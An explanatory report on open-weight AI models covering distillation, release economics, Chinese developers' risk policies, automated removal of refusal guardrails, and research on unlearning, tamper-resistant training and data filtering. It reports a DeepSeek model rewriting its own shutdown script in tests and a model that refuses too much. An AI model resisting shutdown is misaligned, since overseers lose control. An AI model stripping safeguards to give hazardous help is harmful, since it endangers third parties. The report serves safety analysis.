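A closed service usually returns only the words the teacher picked. The formula then reduces to −log *S*(*w*) for each word *w*, and distillation becomes ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. This takes more examples, but each answer may contain a worked solution that the follower would otherwise have to buy from an expert or find by trial and error.

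Distillation can give a follower only some of the teacher's abilities. The student needs its own pre-training first, and it learns best the skills that the prompts exercise. The follower also needs access to the teacher. A developer can detect and close accounts that send huge numbers of systematic prompts, though a determined follower can spread its requests over many accounts. Amodei's call for action against industrial-scale distillation is about this problem. A developer that gives a model only to selected partners, as Anthropic does with Mythos Preview, leaves outsiders with almost no outputs to train on.

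If followers catch up mostly through distillation, developers of closed models could lengthen the lag by guarding access to their services, but this would make little difference if followers rely mostly on published research and their own work. Cloutier and colleagues think distillation speeds up the spread of new methods, but they do not measure how much of the catching up it accounts for.

### Why give a model away?

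A company that publishes weights lets its competitors sell the same model. Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That is twice the volume OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March 2026. So at least some of the money from open-weight models goes to companies that did not train them.

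Publishing a model can still make commercial sense for a company that is behind. Customers have little reason to pay for the second-best closed model, but many want one they can adapt and run on their own machines. A free model attracts programmers, who may later pay for the company's hosted service or larger models. It also puts pressure on the leaders' prices. DeepSeek also cites reasons such as faster academic research and the chance for outsiders to inspect its models.

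It is unclear whether open-weight developers' business strategies can pay for ever larger models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) found that the Chinese developers that now publish many of the strongest open-weight models had a variety of business strategies, none of which had a certain future. It also found that Chinese government support had played a substantial part and might not continue.

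Cheaper training helps less here than one might expect, because the model that a follower has to match keeps changing. The cost of frontier training runs grows by a factor of about 3.5 a year, while the cost of reproducing a fixed capability falls by a factor of about 4.5. Suppose a frontier run costs *C* today, and a follower wants to stay *L* years behind. The model it has to match cost 3.5ᴸ times less than *C* when it was new, and has become 4.5ᴸ times cheaper since. The follower's run therefore costs

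*C* / (3.5 × 4.5)ᴸ.

That is 40% of *C* for a lag of four months, 13% for nine months and 6% for a year. These percentages stay the same as *C* grows, so if the cost of a frontier run rises from $100 million to $4.3 billion in three years, the cost of staying four months behind rises from $40 million to $1.7 billion. Kimi K2.5 is some evidence that followers can do it for less. But keeping up still costs more every year, and a company that publishes its model gives away an increasingly expensive product. A follower that cannot afford this will fall further behind.

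Some companies already publish the weights of only some of their models. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, which were among the strongest available in 2023 and 2024, but according to Epoch AI's data it offered Muse Spark, released in April 2026, only as a service. Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models, but not the weights of some of the largest, including Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025 and Qwen3-Max in September 2025. This lets it attract users with the free models and charge for the best ones.

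However, predictions that the supply of open models will soon end have a poor record. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers have expected the Chinese government to force developers to close their models ever since R1 came out. As of August 2026, Chinese developers were still releasing open models.

### Chinese developers begin to hold back

In the autumn of 2026 several Chinese developers became more cautious about what they released. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson connect these decisions to a government proposal to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure.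 Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons, since it had withheld the weights of large models long before the proposal.

Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI security company Fangcun AI, considers removing material on cyberattacks from the training data a good balance between cost and effectiveness, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). If developers can do this without weakening the rest of the model, downloadable models could fall further behind the frontier in cyber skills while staying close to it in general ability. Ding and Anderson report that the new models are better at defence even though they are worse at attack. It is uncertain how far these skills can be separated, since they draw on much the same knowledge.

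Z.ai, by contrast, carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3's weights in August. The warnings gave those organisations time to make repairs, but they did not make the model harmless. GLM-5.3 built the Firefox attacks in Epoch AI's experiment.

DeepSeek has gone furthest in writing down its rules. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control over AI. As ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains, DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed ones. It does this separately for each of the four risks, because a model that is mediocre overall may still be among the best at something dangerous. The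 result decides what has to happen before DeepSeek publishes the weights:

| Level | The model's ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed ones | Analysis of the model against DeepSeek's "red lines", measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
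| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | Documented proof of a safety margin below the red lines, and approval by the committee |

A red line is a degree of danger that DeepSeek regards as unacceptable. The company decides separately whether to offer a model as a service and whether to publish its weights. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that every model DeepSeek plans to publish will be tested without the guardrails of the company's own service. Those guardrails can make a large difference. About a week before DeepSeek's policy came out, the safety organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without them, and in 12% with filters switched on.

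Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) points out that DeepSeek has not withheld the weights of any particular model under the policy. If open-weight models remain several months behind the closed frontier, few of DeepSeek's models will reach L3. The policy also leaves a lot to the company's judgement. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert opinion instead of numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin.

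DeepSeek's levels also depend on what other companies release. Suppose DeepSeek holds back a model because it is better at cyberattacks than any open-weight model. If Moonshot then publishes a stronger one, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and needs only the standard assessment. This makes some sense, because withholding a model achieves little when people can download a better one. But if every developer used this rule, one careless release would loosen the conditions for all of them. Similarly, as closed models improve, a model that DeepSeek once placed at L3 will drop to L2, though it still must not cross the red lines.

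If developers stopped releasing open-weight models altogether, the existing weights would stay in circulation, and people could still use GLM-5.3 for anything it can already do. The lag behind the frontier would grow by a month every month, and a capability that no open-weight model had yet reached would stay out of reach for anyone who couldn't train, distil or steal a model that had it.

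## How do models come to have no guardrails?

The argument's third premise is that some people who obtain a capable model will not keep guardrails on it. A developer may release a model with few guardrails, or someone may strip them from a copy later. Stripping is easier to document, because people advertise that a model has been stripped, while developers rarely announce which guardrails they left out.

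### Releases without published safety tests

Outsiders cannot see how much work a developer put into its guardrails, so they look for published test results. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis reported on 857 models that nine large Chinese developers had released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found a published safety result for only 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Nine of those results were available by launch. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

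These figures measure what companies publish, and they count a result only if it is a specific finding about a named model, such as how often it refuses harmful requests. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. A developer that tested its largest model and released it in eight sizes would get credit for one release in eight. The total also includes 116 research models. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so the 3.6% can't show that Chinese developers disclose less.

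A model may have been tested even if no result has been published for it. In July 2025 CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, released evaluations of 15 models from three companies. Its tests have found serious risks in Chinese models, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT reports most of these risks without naming the model.

The gap is more worrying for the strongest models. SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public test results covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. Z.ai had reported no cyber test results, although the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that its GLM-5.2 model probably had the greatest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model when it came out.

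For a comparison across countries there is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine developers on evidence gathered up to June 2026. The overall grades cover much besides guardrails, including protection for whistleblowers and sales to armed forces. The index also collects facts that bear more directly on guardrails:

| Developer | Overall grade | Published tests of biological and chemical risk | Resistance to jailbreaks (1 is best) | Weights of its best model |
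|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Yes | 0.94 | Private |
| OpenAI | C | Yes | 0.99 | Private |
| Google DeepMind | C | Yes | 0.87 | Private |
| Meta | D+ | Yes | No score | Private |
| Z.ai | D− | No details | 0.80 | Public |
| Alibaba | D− | None found | 0.99 | Private |
| xAI | F | Yes | 0.91 | Private |
| DeepSeek | F | None found | 0.68 | Public |
| Mistral | F | None found | 0.47 | Public |

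Alibaba published no biological or chemical tests for its flagship, yet a model from the same series resisted jailbreaks as well as OpenAI's did. A developer can evidently train a model to refuse well while publishing little about how it does so. But the three developers that publish the weights of their best models have the three lowest scores for jailbreak resistance. None of the three had added any protection against tampering, which the next section covers.

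A model can also be good at refusing harmful requests in general yet refuse almost none on a particular dangerous subject. The index includes a set of expert virology questions that a model should refuse, and a lower score is better. Anthropic's model scored 42, xAI's 44 and OpenAI's 84, while the models from Google DeepMind, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral all scored 98 or more. If the scores are percentages of questions answered, as they appear to be, those five models refused almost none of the questions.

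### Why a developer might leave guardrails out

The leading companies have spent millions of dollars on guardrails and employ large numbers of people to teach their models what to refuse. Most of the benefit goes to strangers who might otherwise have been harmed, and no customer pays extra for that. Developers would have more reason to build guardrails if they could be made to pay for the harm, but that depends on liability law.

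Guardrails can also make the product worse. Users complain when a model refuses a harmless request, and training hard for refusals usually leads to more of these mistakes. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 may be an example. Of the eight models that the Future of Life Institute lists, it scored highest on a test of whether models refuse requests that break laws and company policies. But it scored 0.46 on another test, which rewards a balance between being helpful and being harmless, and no other model scored below 0.75. The most likely explanation is that it refuses too much.

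Competition makes both drawbacks harder to accept. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* describes how Baidu released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025 under pressure from successful open rivals, although its chief executive had argued for closed models. A company trying to catch up has little reason to spend weeks training a model to refuse harmful requests when its rivals skip that step. Leading companies face pressure too. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause when their models approach certain dangers, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

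The law may not require guardrails in the model itself. SemiAnalysis notes that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to assess a model according to its capabilities. A company can comply by filtering what its own chatbot says. DeepSeek has said that a "risk control system" deals with its model's weakness against jailbreaks, but testers still easily got prohibited answers on its website, according to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*. Such a system stays on the company's servers when the company releases the weights. The Chinese government also has reasons not to burden these releases. Webster observes that they have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world and may win goodwill for the country.

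Open-weight developers have another reason to spend less on refusal training. If anyone can remove the refusals in minutes, thorough training protects only against people who won't bother to remove them. That may be a large group, so the training still has some value, but open-weight developers have a weaker case for paying for it than closed developers do.

These incentives can change, as China's proposed export ban on cyber tools may already show. DeepSeek also published its policy on severe risks six months after the index stopped collecting evidence.

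### Why refusals come off so easily

By the time refusal training starts, the model can already answer many biology questions, usually tell a dangerous question from an innocent one, and write a polite refusal. The training only has to connect the last two abilities, so that the model refuses dangerous questions. This takes relatively few examples because the model isn't learning a new subject.

The same economy makes a guardrail easier to remove. The model already knows the biology, so someone only has to break the connection that leads it to refuse. Removing a guardrail therefore costs little compared with training a model, and the cost need not rise much as the model becomes more knowledgeable.

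Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested how much knowledge survives refusal training. They compared released versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models with versions stripped of their guardrails. Stripping made no significant difference to the models' scores on a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons. Neither version did badly, as both would have if refusal training had erased that knowledge. On harmless trivia questions, some stripped models' answers were rated 10 to 30 percentage points lower, but others' ratings barely fell. The drop was smaller in larger models.

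### Measuring what a guardrail holds back

A model can help with a dangerous task only if it knows the answer and is willing to give it. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore multiply two numbers:

*E* = *Q* × *R*.

*Q* is the share of questions the model gets right on the test of hazardous knowledge, and *R* is the share of openly dangerous requests it complies with. Their product, *E*, is the model's "effective dangerous capabilities". The safety gap is *E* for the version without guardrails minus *E* for the guarded one.

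Llama models with 1 billion weights got about 55% of the biology test questions right, and those with 405 billion got about 85%. Guarded versions typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, and stripped versions with up to 95%. Suppose, for illustration, that stripping raises compliance from 4% to 90% whatever the model's size. Then *E*, accuracy times compliance, rises by 0.47 for the small model, from 0.55 × 0.04 = 0.022 to 0.55 × 0.90 = 0.495. For the large model it rises by 0.73, from 0.034 to 0.765. The large model therefore looks almost as harmless as the small one while both are guarded, but its *E* is much higher once both are stripped.

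The measured results followed this pattern. In both families the gap grew with model size, while *E* for most of the guarded versions stayed below 0.05. One exception, a guarded model with 70 billion weights, complied much more often than the rest.

The measure is crude. It understates the growth because each test question has four possible answers, so guessing alone would get about 25% right. With the effect of guessing removed, the small model scores 40% and the large one 80%, and the gap in the example doubles with size, from 0.34 to 0.69. The measure may also overstate the danger, because the test questions are harmless in themselves and a model that answers them well may do worse on a truly dangerous request. Choosing the right answer from four is also very different from guiding someone through laboratory work. Dombrowski and colleagues studied only two families, both with ordinary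 refusal training, so the figures do not show how a model with stronger protection would fare.

Even so, the result affects how to read published safety tests. A refusal score measures the model as its developer released it. For a closed model, that is the version people will use, but a malicious user would run an open-weight model with its guardrails removed, and the score is a poor guide to how that version behaves. SemiAnalysis counted refusal scores as published safety results, so even the 31 models with a result may lack one that covers copies without guardrails.

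### Counting stripped models

Removing guardrails still took some expertise when Gopal and colleagues made their $200 estimate in 2023. Since then people have written software that does it automatically. In May 2026 the Financial Times used one such program to remove the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware (*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, in The Irish Times). The altered model answered questions that the original had refused. In tests by the newspaper and Alice, an AI security company, an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 also answered questions about chemical weapons and wrote code for stealing credit card details. Google called the problem "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

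Most people who want a stripped model don't need the software, because they can download one that somebody else has made. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, listed over 6,000 in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR. The count covers only models stripped with one popular technique, so the full number is higher. Stripped models are still a small part of the site. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 100,000 derivatives there, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*.

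The largest figure in circulation comes from the creator of the program that the Financial Times used, who is not a neutral source on its popularity. He told the newspaper that people had made more than 3,500 models with it and that these had been downloaded 13 million times, an average of about 3,700 downloads per model.

Even an accurate count of downloads would reveal little about use. One person may download the same model several times or try twenty and keep none, and automated systems download models too. Someone can also download a model once and pass copies to any number of people without adding to the total. Meinhardt and Nong note that no central source records how people use open models, since they can run them on any suitable computer. A stripped model works offline, so neither its original developer nor the website that hosted it can see what anyone asks. The evidence is mostly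 anecdotal. For example, people on social media say they use these models to generate pornography, and one member of a cybercrime forum recommended a stripping program to another.

### Who wants a model that never refuses?

Many of the reasons for wanting an unguarded model are legitimate. A security tester hired by a company to break into its network needs the same code as a criminal hacker, and a guarded model often cannot distinguish between the two. Noam Schwartz, the head of Alice, told NPR that unguarded models help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals. A researcher at an American counterterrorism centre suggested that the police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Other users are tired of refusals to innocent questions.

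The programmer who wrote the stripping program objects to guardrails on political grounds. He compares a language model to a search engine and dislikes a few companies deciding what everyone may ask. If only the powerful have unrestricted models, he argues, they will keep their power permanently. The argument is somewhat persuasive for questions about politics or sex, where companies' rules are often a matter of taste. It is much less persuasive for instructions on making a pathogen, which would be dangerous to publish no matter who made the rule. But stripping a model usually removes its refusals on all these subjects together, even when the person doing it objects only to the ones about politics or sex.

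Developers can serve some professional users by giving vetted testers a less restricted closed model, as Anthropic does with Mythos Preview. That doesn't help people who want privacy or who object to the vetting. As long as some of them strip the guardrails from open-weight models and share the results, someone with worse intentions can download the same models.

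## Can guardrails be built into the weights?

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place, so people can strip the refusals from an open-weight model in minutes. Researchers have tried three ways to make this harder. Unlearning is meant to erase the knowledge from a finished model. Tamper-resistant training prepares the weights so that attempts to retrain them fail. Data filtering removes hazardous material from the training text, so that the model never learns it.

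All of these methods aim to increase tamper resistance, the effort someone with the weights needs to undo a guardrail. Researchers usually measure it by counting steps of adversarial fine-tuning, which is fine-tuning meant to restore a blocked ability. In each step, the model processes a small batch of text and the training algorithm adjusts the weights once. The count is only a rough guide to the computation required, because batches differ in size and a step takes more computation on a larger model.

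### Making a finished model forget

Unlearning starts with two collections of text. The "forget set" covers the hazardous subject, and the "retain set" covers things the model should still be able to do. The developer then trains the model to perform badly on the forget set and as well as before on the retain set.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested one of the strongest methods, called circuit breaking. When a model reads a text *x*, each layer produces a long list of numbers, which the next layer uses. Call this list *h*₀(*x*) in the original model and *h*(*x*) in the altered one. Circuit breaking adjusts the model until

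cos(*h*(*x*), *h*₀(*x*)) ≈ 0 for texts in the forget set, and

*h*(*x*) ≈ *h*₀(*x*) for texts in the retain set.

A cosine of zero means the new list points in a direction unrelated to the old one. The later layers then receive scrambled input when the subject is hazardous and normal input otherwise.

This works well as long as nobody changes the weights. On multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons, circuit breaking suppressed the right answers slightly better than data filtering did. But it quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The model can't have learned the biology from those articles, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Casper and colleagues report that dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning have consistently been enough to undo unlearning.

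### Training against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes TAR, a method that makes tampering part of training. TAR starts with a model that already has an ordinary guardrail, such as refusals or unlearning. In each round, the training program runs a short fine-tuning attack on a copy of the model and measures how much of the blocked ability comes back. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. After many rounds against different attacks, fine-tuning the resulting model should restore little of the blocked ability.

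If θ stands for the weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, the training tries to minimise

λ₁ × average of *L*₁(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × *L*₂(θ).

*L*₁ is large when the attacked copy has recovered the blocked ability, and *L*₂ is large when the original has lost useful abilities. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between resistance and usefulness.

The choice of *L*₁ was crucial. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making the attacker's prediction errors as large as possible, the errors rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack, but the attack soon recovered. They had more success rewarding uncertainty about the next word in the attacked copy, which held back the simulated attacks throughout.

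They tried up to 28 attacks on the finished models, many unlike those used in training, and reported resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. This was the first strong result of its kind for language models, but it has not held up well in other researchers' tests.

### How the defences fared in independent tests

Each team that proposed a defence used to choose its own attacks and measure of success, which made the results hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering, from careless fine-tuning on harmless text to deliberate attacks. Five of the models were versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened, one of them with TAR.

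For each model and each kind of tampering, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. Without this limit, tampering could look more successful than it was. One Qwen model fell from 59% to 18% on that test when they tampered with it as aggressively as possible. It answered dangerous requests, but its answers were probably of little use.

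Hossain and colleagues scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly a model answered dangerous requests. All 21 models scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. The TAR model's highest score was 0.12 lower than the highest score of the same model without hardening. However, TAR had already cut the model's score on the general test from about 0.45 to 0.18, partly because the model no longer gave its answers in the required format. The researchers also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks without a serious loss of ability.

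One of their experiments helps explain why defences look better in the papers that introduce them. When the researchers tuned a defence called Booster against a deliberately weakened attack, it cut one model's harmfulness after tampering from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness still reached at least 0.82 with every version of the defences in this experiment. Casper and colleagues describe the same gap across the field. Inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while other researchers' tests find resistance to several hundred steps at best. In May 2026, Kuo, Smith and Yadav found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that defences built to withstand fine-tuning also often fail against simpler kinds of tampering.

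### Leaving the knowledge out

Hossain and colleagues studied only defences meant to make a model refuse dangerous requests, and left out those meant to keep it from learning the subject. O'Brien and colleagues tried to produce models that had never learned the hazardous material. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text per model, varying how much hazardous biology they removed from the training data.

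The filter had two stages. In the first, a simple program searched the training data for documents with at least two technical terms from a list, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 scientific papers on subjects relevant to biological weapons. More than 90% of the documents had fewer than two of these terms and needed no further checks. The rest could go to the second stage, a classifier trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents to tell hazardous biology from harmless text. Running the classifier took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

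The strictest filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word search had caught. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.4% in the final phase. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase only, which lowered the share removed there to 5%. To keep the amount of training equal, the filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice.

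Multiple-choice questions make it hard to test whether a model lacks knowledge, because the options can contain clues to the answer. On the standard test of weapons-related biology, always picking the longest of the four options gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a harder format in which the model doesn't see the options side by side. In that format the filtered models did no better than chance. They found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

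They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology, training them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered subjects. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, more than ten times as much as models with the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which had undone circuit breaking, had no effect on the filtered models.

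Filtering failed as a safeguard when the missing facts were in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well. They lacked the facts but could still read and reason about biology. A filtered model that can search the web can look up much of what its developer left out of the training data.

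Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model impaired its use of the summary, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. They point out that if the facts are easy to find, a person could look them up without the model, so the model adds less. This is only partly reassuring, because an expert searches better than a novice and understands more of the results, and a model might give a novice some of that advantage. Casper and colleagues know of no test of whether large models are worse at searching a field when they lack knowledge of it.

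### Is it the missing knowledge that protects the model?

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute the obvious explanation for these results, that filtered models take longer to retrain because they have more to learn. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* shows mathematically that how fast a model relearns something depends on how its weights respond to training, as well as on the information they contain. Two models can lack the same information and still differ greatly in how fast they acquire it. Removing information therefore cannot guarantee resistance by itself.

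They also retested two of the *Deep Ignorance* models. After brief training on biology questions, the unfiltered model answered 68.9% correctly and the filtered one 58.5%. The researchers then made a change to the filtered model that took little compute and did not affect its answers before training. After the same training, the changed model scored 69.3%, so its apparent resistance to the training had disappeared.

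On questions that were not part of the training, the filtered model scored 45.3% without the change and 54% with it, still below the unfiltered model's 60%. The experiment was three runs of only 293 steps, so it can't show what would happen over 10,000. It does show that a developer should not assume a model has the published resistance just because the filter worked.

### Which knowledge can developers filter out?

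OpenAI had less success with filtering. Casper and colleagues report that one implementation was ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, citing the company's worst-case risk test (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computation filtering took, so it is hard to say why filtering worked in one case and failed in the other. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, suggest that the details of the filter matter a great deal.

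The evidence so far suggests that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, and less well when it removes only a narrow topic within one. For example, a model that knows the rest of virology may be able to work out much of what was removed.

Filtering training data does little to prevent bad behaviour, though it can remove dangerous knowledge. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works on something like a fact about a virus because the fact is precise and appears in relatively few documents, so a developer can remove most of its sources. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request requires no particular fact, so on their account a model can learn such behaviour from almost any text, and may even need examples of it to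 recognise what it should avoid.

Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit a model's hacking ability, which is closely tied to its usefulness for defence. The Chinese developers who recently reduced their models' cyberattack skills may provide some evidence, if they let others test which of those skills tampering restores.

Better filters could reduce the loss of useful text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that a model could still learn from the harmless text around a dangerous sentence. They used medicine as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge, and tried to keep models from learning it while preserving their knowledge of biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model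 trained with a 7,000th of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about a 30th. The token-filtered model did about as well as guessing on medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model must know about a danger to refuse to discuss it. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered ones. A developer could therefore use both filtering and refusal training on the same subject.

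### What researchers still don't know how to do

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems, ranging from the choice of training data to tracking models after release. Several concern the limits of filtering. Images and video can carry the same information as hazardous text. Larger models learn more from each example, so they may need stricter filters. Larger models may also derive dangerous knowledge from documents that are individually harmless. A developer may discover that a filter was too weak only at the end of a long training run, and would then have to start again.

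Some researchers have tried teaching models falsehoods about dangerous subjects instead of leaving those subjects out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to insert errors into scientific papers, then trained another model on the altered papers along with its other data. This often raised the trained model's score on the biology test. The researchers suspect that even false biology familiarised the model with the subject and helped it guess.

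Resistance to tampering is also hard to test, because there are many ways to tamper with a model and nobody knows which ones a tester can safely leave out. Most developers of frontier open-weight models do not report such tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one such model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published results from adversarial fine-tuning done before release.

A developer can also withhold part of the model. In a split deployment, users run most of the layers on their own machines and the developer keeps the rest on its servers. Attackers have found it easy to reconstruct the missing part when it is small, and constant communication between the two parts slows the model down. In principle, a developer could also encrypt the weights so that they work only with its cooperation, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of weights. Casper and colleagues see such arrangements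 mainly as a way to watch how people use a model before releasing it fully.

### The ceiling on tamper resistance

Even a perfect method would face an economic limit. Let *C* be the circumvention cost, the money needed to recover a blocked capability from a guarded open-weight model, and let *T* be the cost of training an equivalent unguarded model from scratch. An attacker can choose the cheaper route, so the price of the capability is

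*P* = min(*C*, *T*).

Raising *C* above *T* achieves nothing, and *T* falls every year. Tamirisa and colleagues accepted this limit when they designed TAR, assuming that no attacker would spend a significant share of the original training computation on tampering, because such an attacker could train its own model instead. The real limit may be well below *T*, because the original training covered many subjects and an attacker needs only one.

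For small models the limit is very low. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per weight per token, or about 2.3 × 10²² calculations for each *Deep Ignorance* model. That would cost roughly $30,000 on Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed and rented for $2 an hour. If training costs fall 4.2 times a year, close to the standard estimate, the limit drops below $10,000 within a year. For a model that costs $10 million to train, the limit would take almost five years to fall that far.

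Suppose a developer wants to keep the circumvention cost above $10,000 for three years. If that cost also falls 4.2 times a year, it must start at

$10,000 × 4.2³ ≈ $740,000.

The attacks on the *Deep Ignorance* models cost far less. They took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours, which comes to about $70 at $2 per chip-hour and about $200 at three times that price. Starting from $200, a guardrail would have to become about 3,700 times as expensive to remove.

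Larger models might provide some of this increase. Suppose that the circumvention cost depends on the number of weights *N* as

*C* = *C*₀ (*N*/*N*₀)ᵏ,

where *C*₀ is the cost for a model with *N*₀ weights. If *k* is 1, a model with ten times as many weights costs ten times as much to tamper with. If *k* is 2, it costs a hundred times as much. Going from 7 billion to 700 billion weights multiplies *N* by 100, so *k* must satisfy

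100ᵏ = 740,000 / 200 ≈ 3,700,

which gives a *k* of about 1.8. The result depends heavily on the starting cost and on how fast costs fall:

| Circumvention cost at 7 billion weights today | *k* needed if costs fall 4.2 times a year | *k* needed if costs fall 1.4 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| $1,000 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| $10,000 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

For a model with 70 billion weights, each value of *k* would have to be twice as high.

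### How firm are these numbers?

The $200 is a lower bound on the cost of that kind of attack. The filtered models were still resistant when the attacks ended after 10,000 steps, so full recovery would have taken longer. More steps would add little to the cost, however. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attacker could also pay less than $200 by finding a better method or putting the missing facts in the prompt.

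The $200 covers only computation, and the training text may cost much more. O'Brien and colleagues used test questions and texts that had cost over $200,000 to create. They think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on suitable text and would need expert help. Dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble than the harmless substitute used in research.

This changes the calculation, because expert work does not get cheaper at the same rate as computing. If *D* is the cost of the text, *F* the cost of computation today and *r* the yearly factor by which computation gets cheaper, the circumvention cost after *t* years is

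*C*(*t*) = *D* + *F* / *r*ᵗ.

If *D* alone is more than $10,000, the guardrail will hold against someone with a $10,000 budget no matter how cheap chips become, provided that training a new model also stays too expensive. But somebody has to assemble the text only once. After that it can circulate like any other file, and *D* falls to almost nothing for everyone who obtains it. Better language models may also help people find and write the text.

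Nobody appears to have published a measurement of *k* for filtered language models. A *k* of 1 is a natural starting point, because the computation for each fine-tuning step is roughly proportional to the number of weights. For *k* to be 1.8, the larger model would also have to need about 37 times as many steps. It could just as well need fewer, because larger models tend to learn from fewer examples and can draw on more related knowledge.

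The closest evidence is mixed. Rathi and Radford found that filtering had a stronger effect on larger models, but they measured how much the models failed to learn in the main training run, and a large gap in knowledge may still take little further training to fill. Hossain and colleagues tampered with two models of 32 and 70 billion weights and found them at least about as vulnerable as the 8-billion-weight models. These models had ordinary refusal training, though, so the result may not apply to models that never learned the subject.

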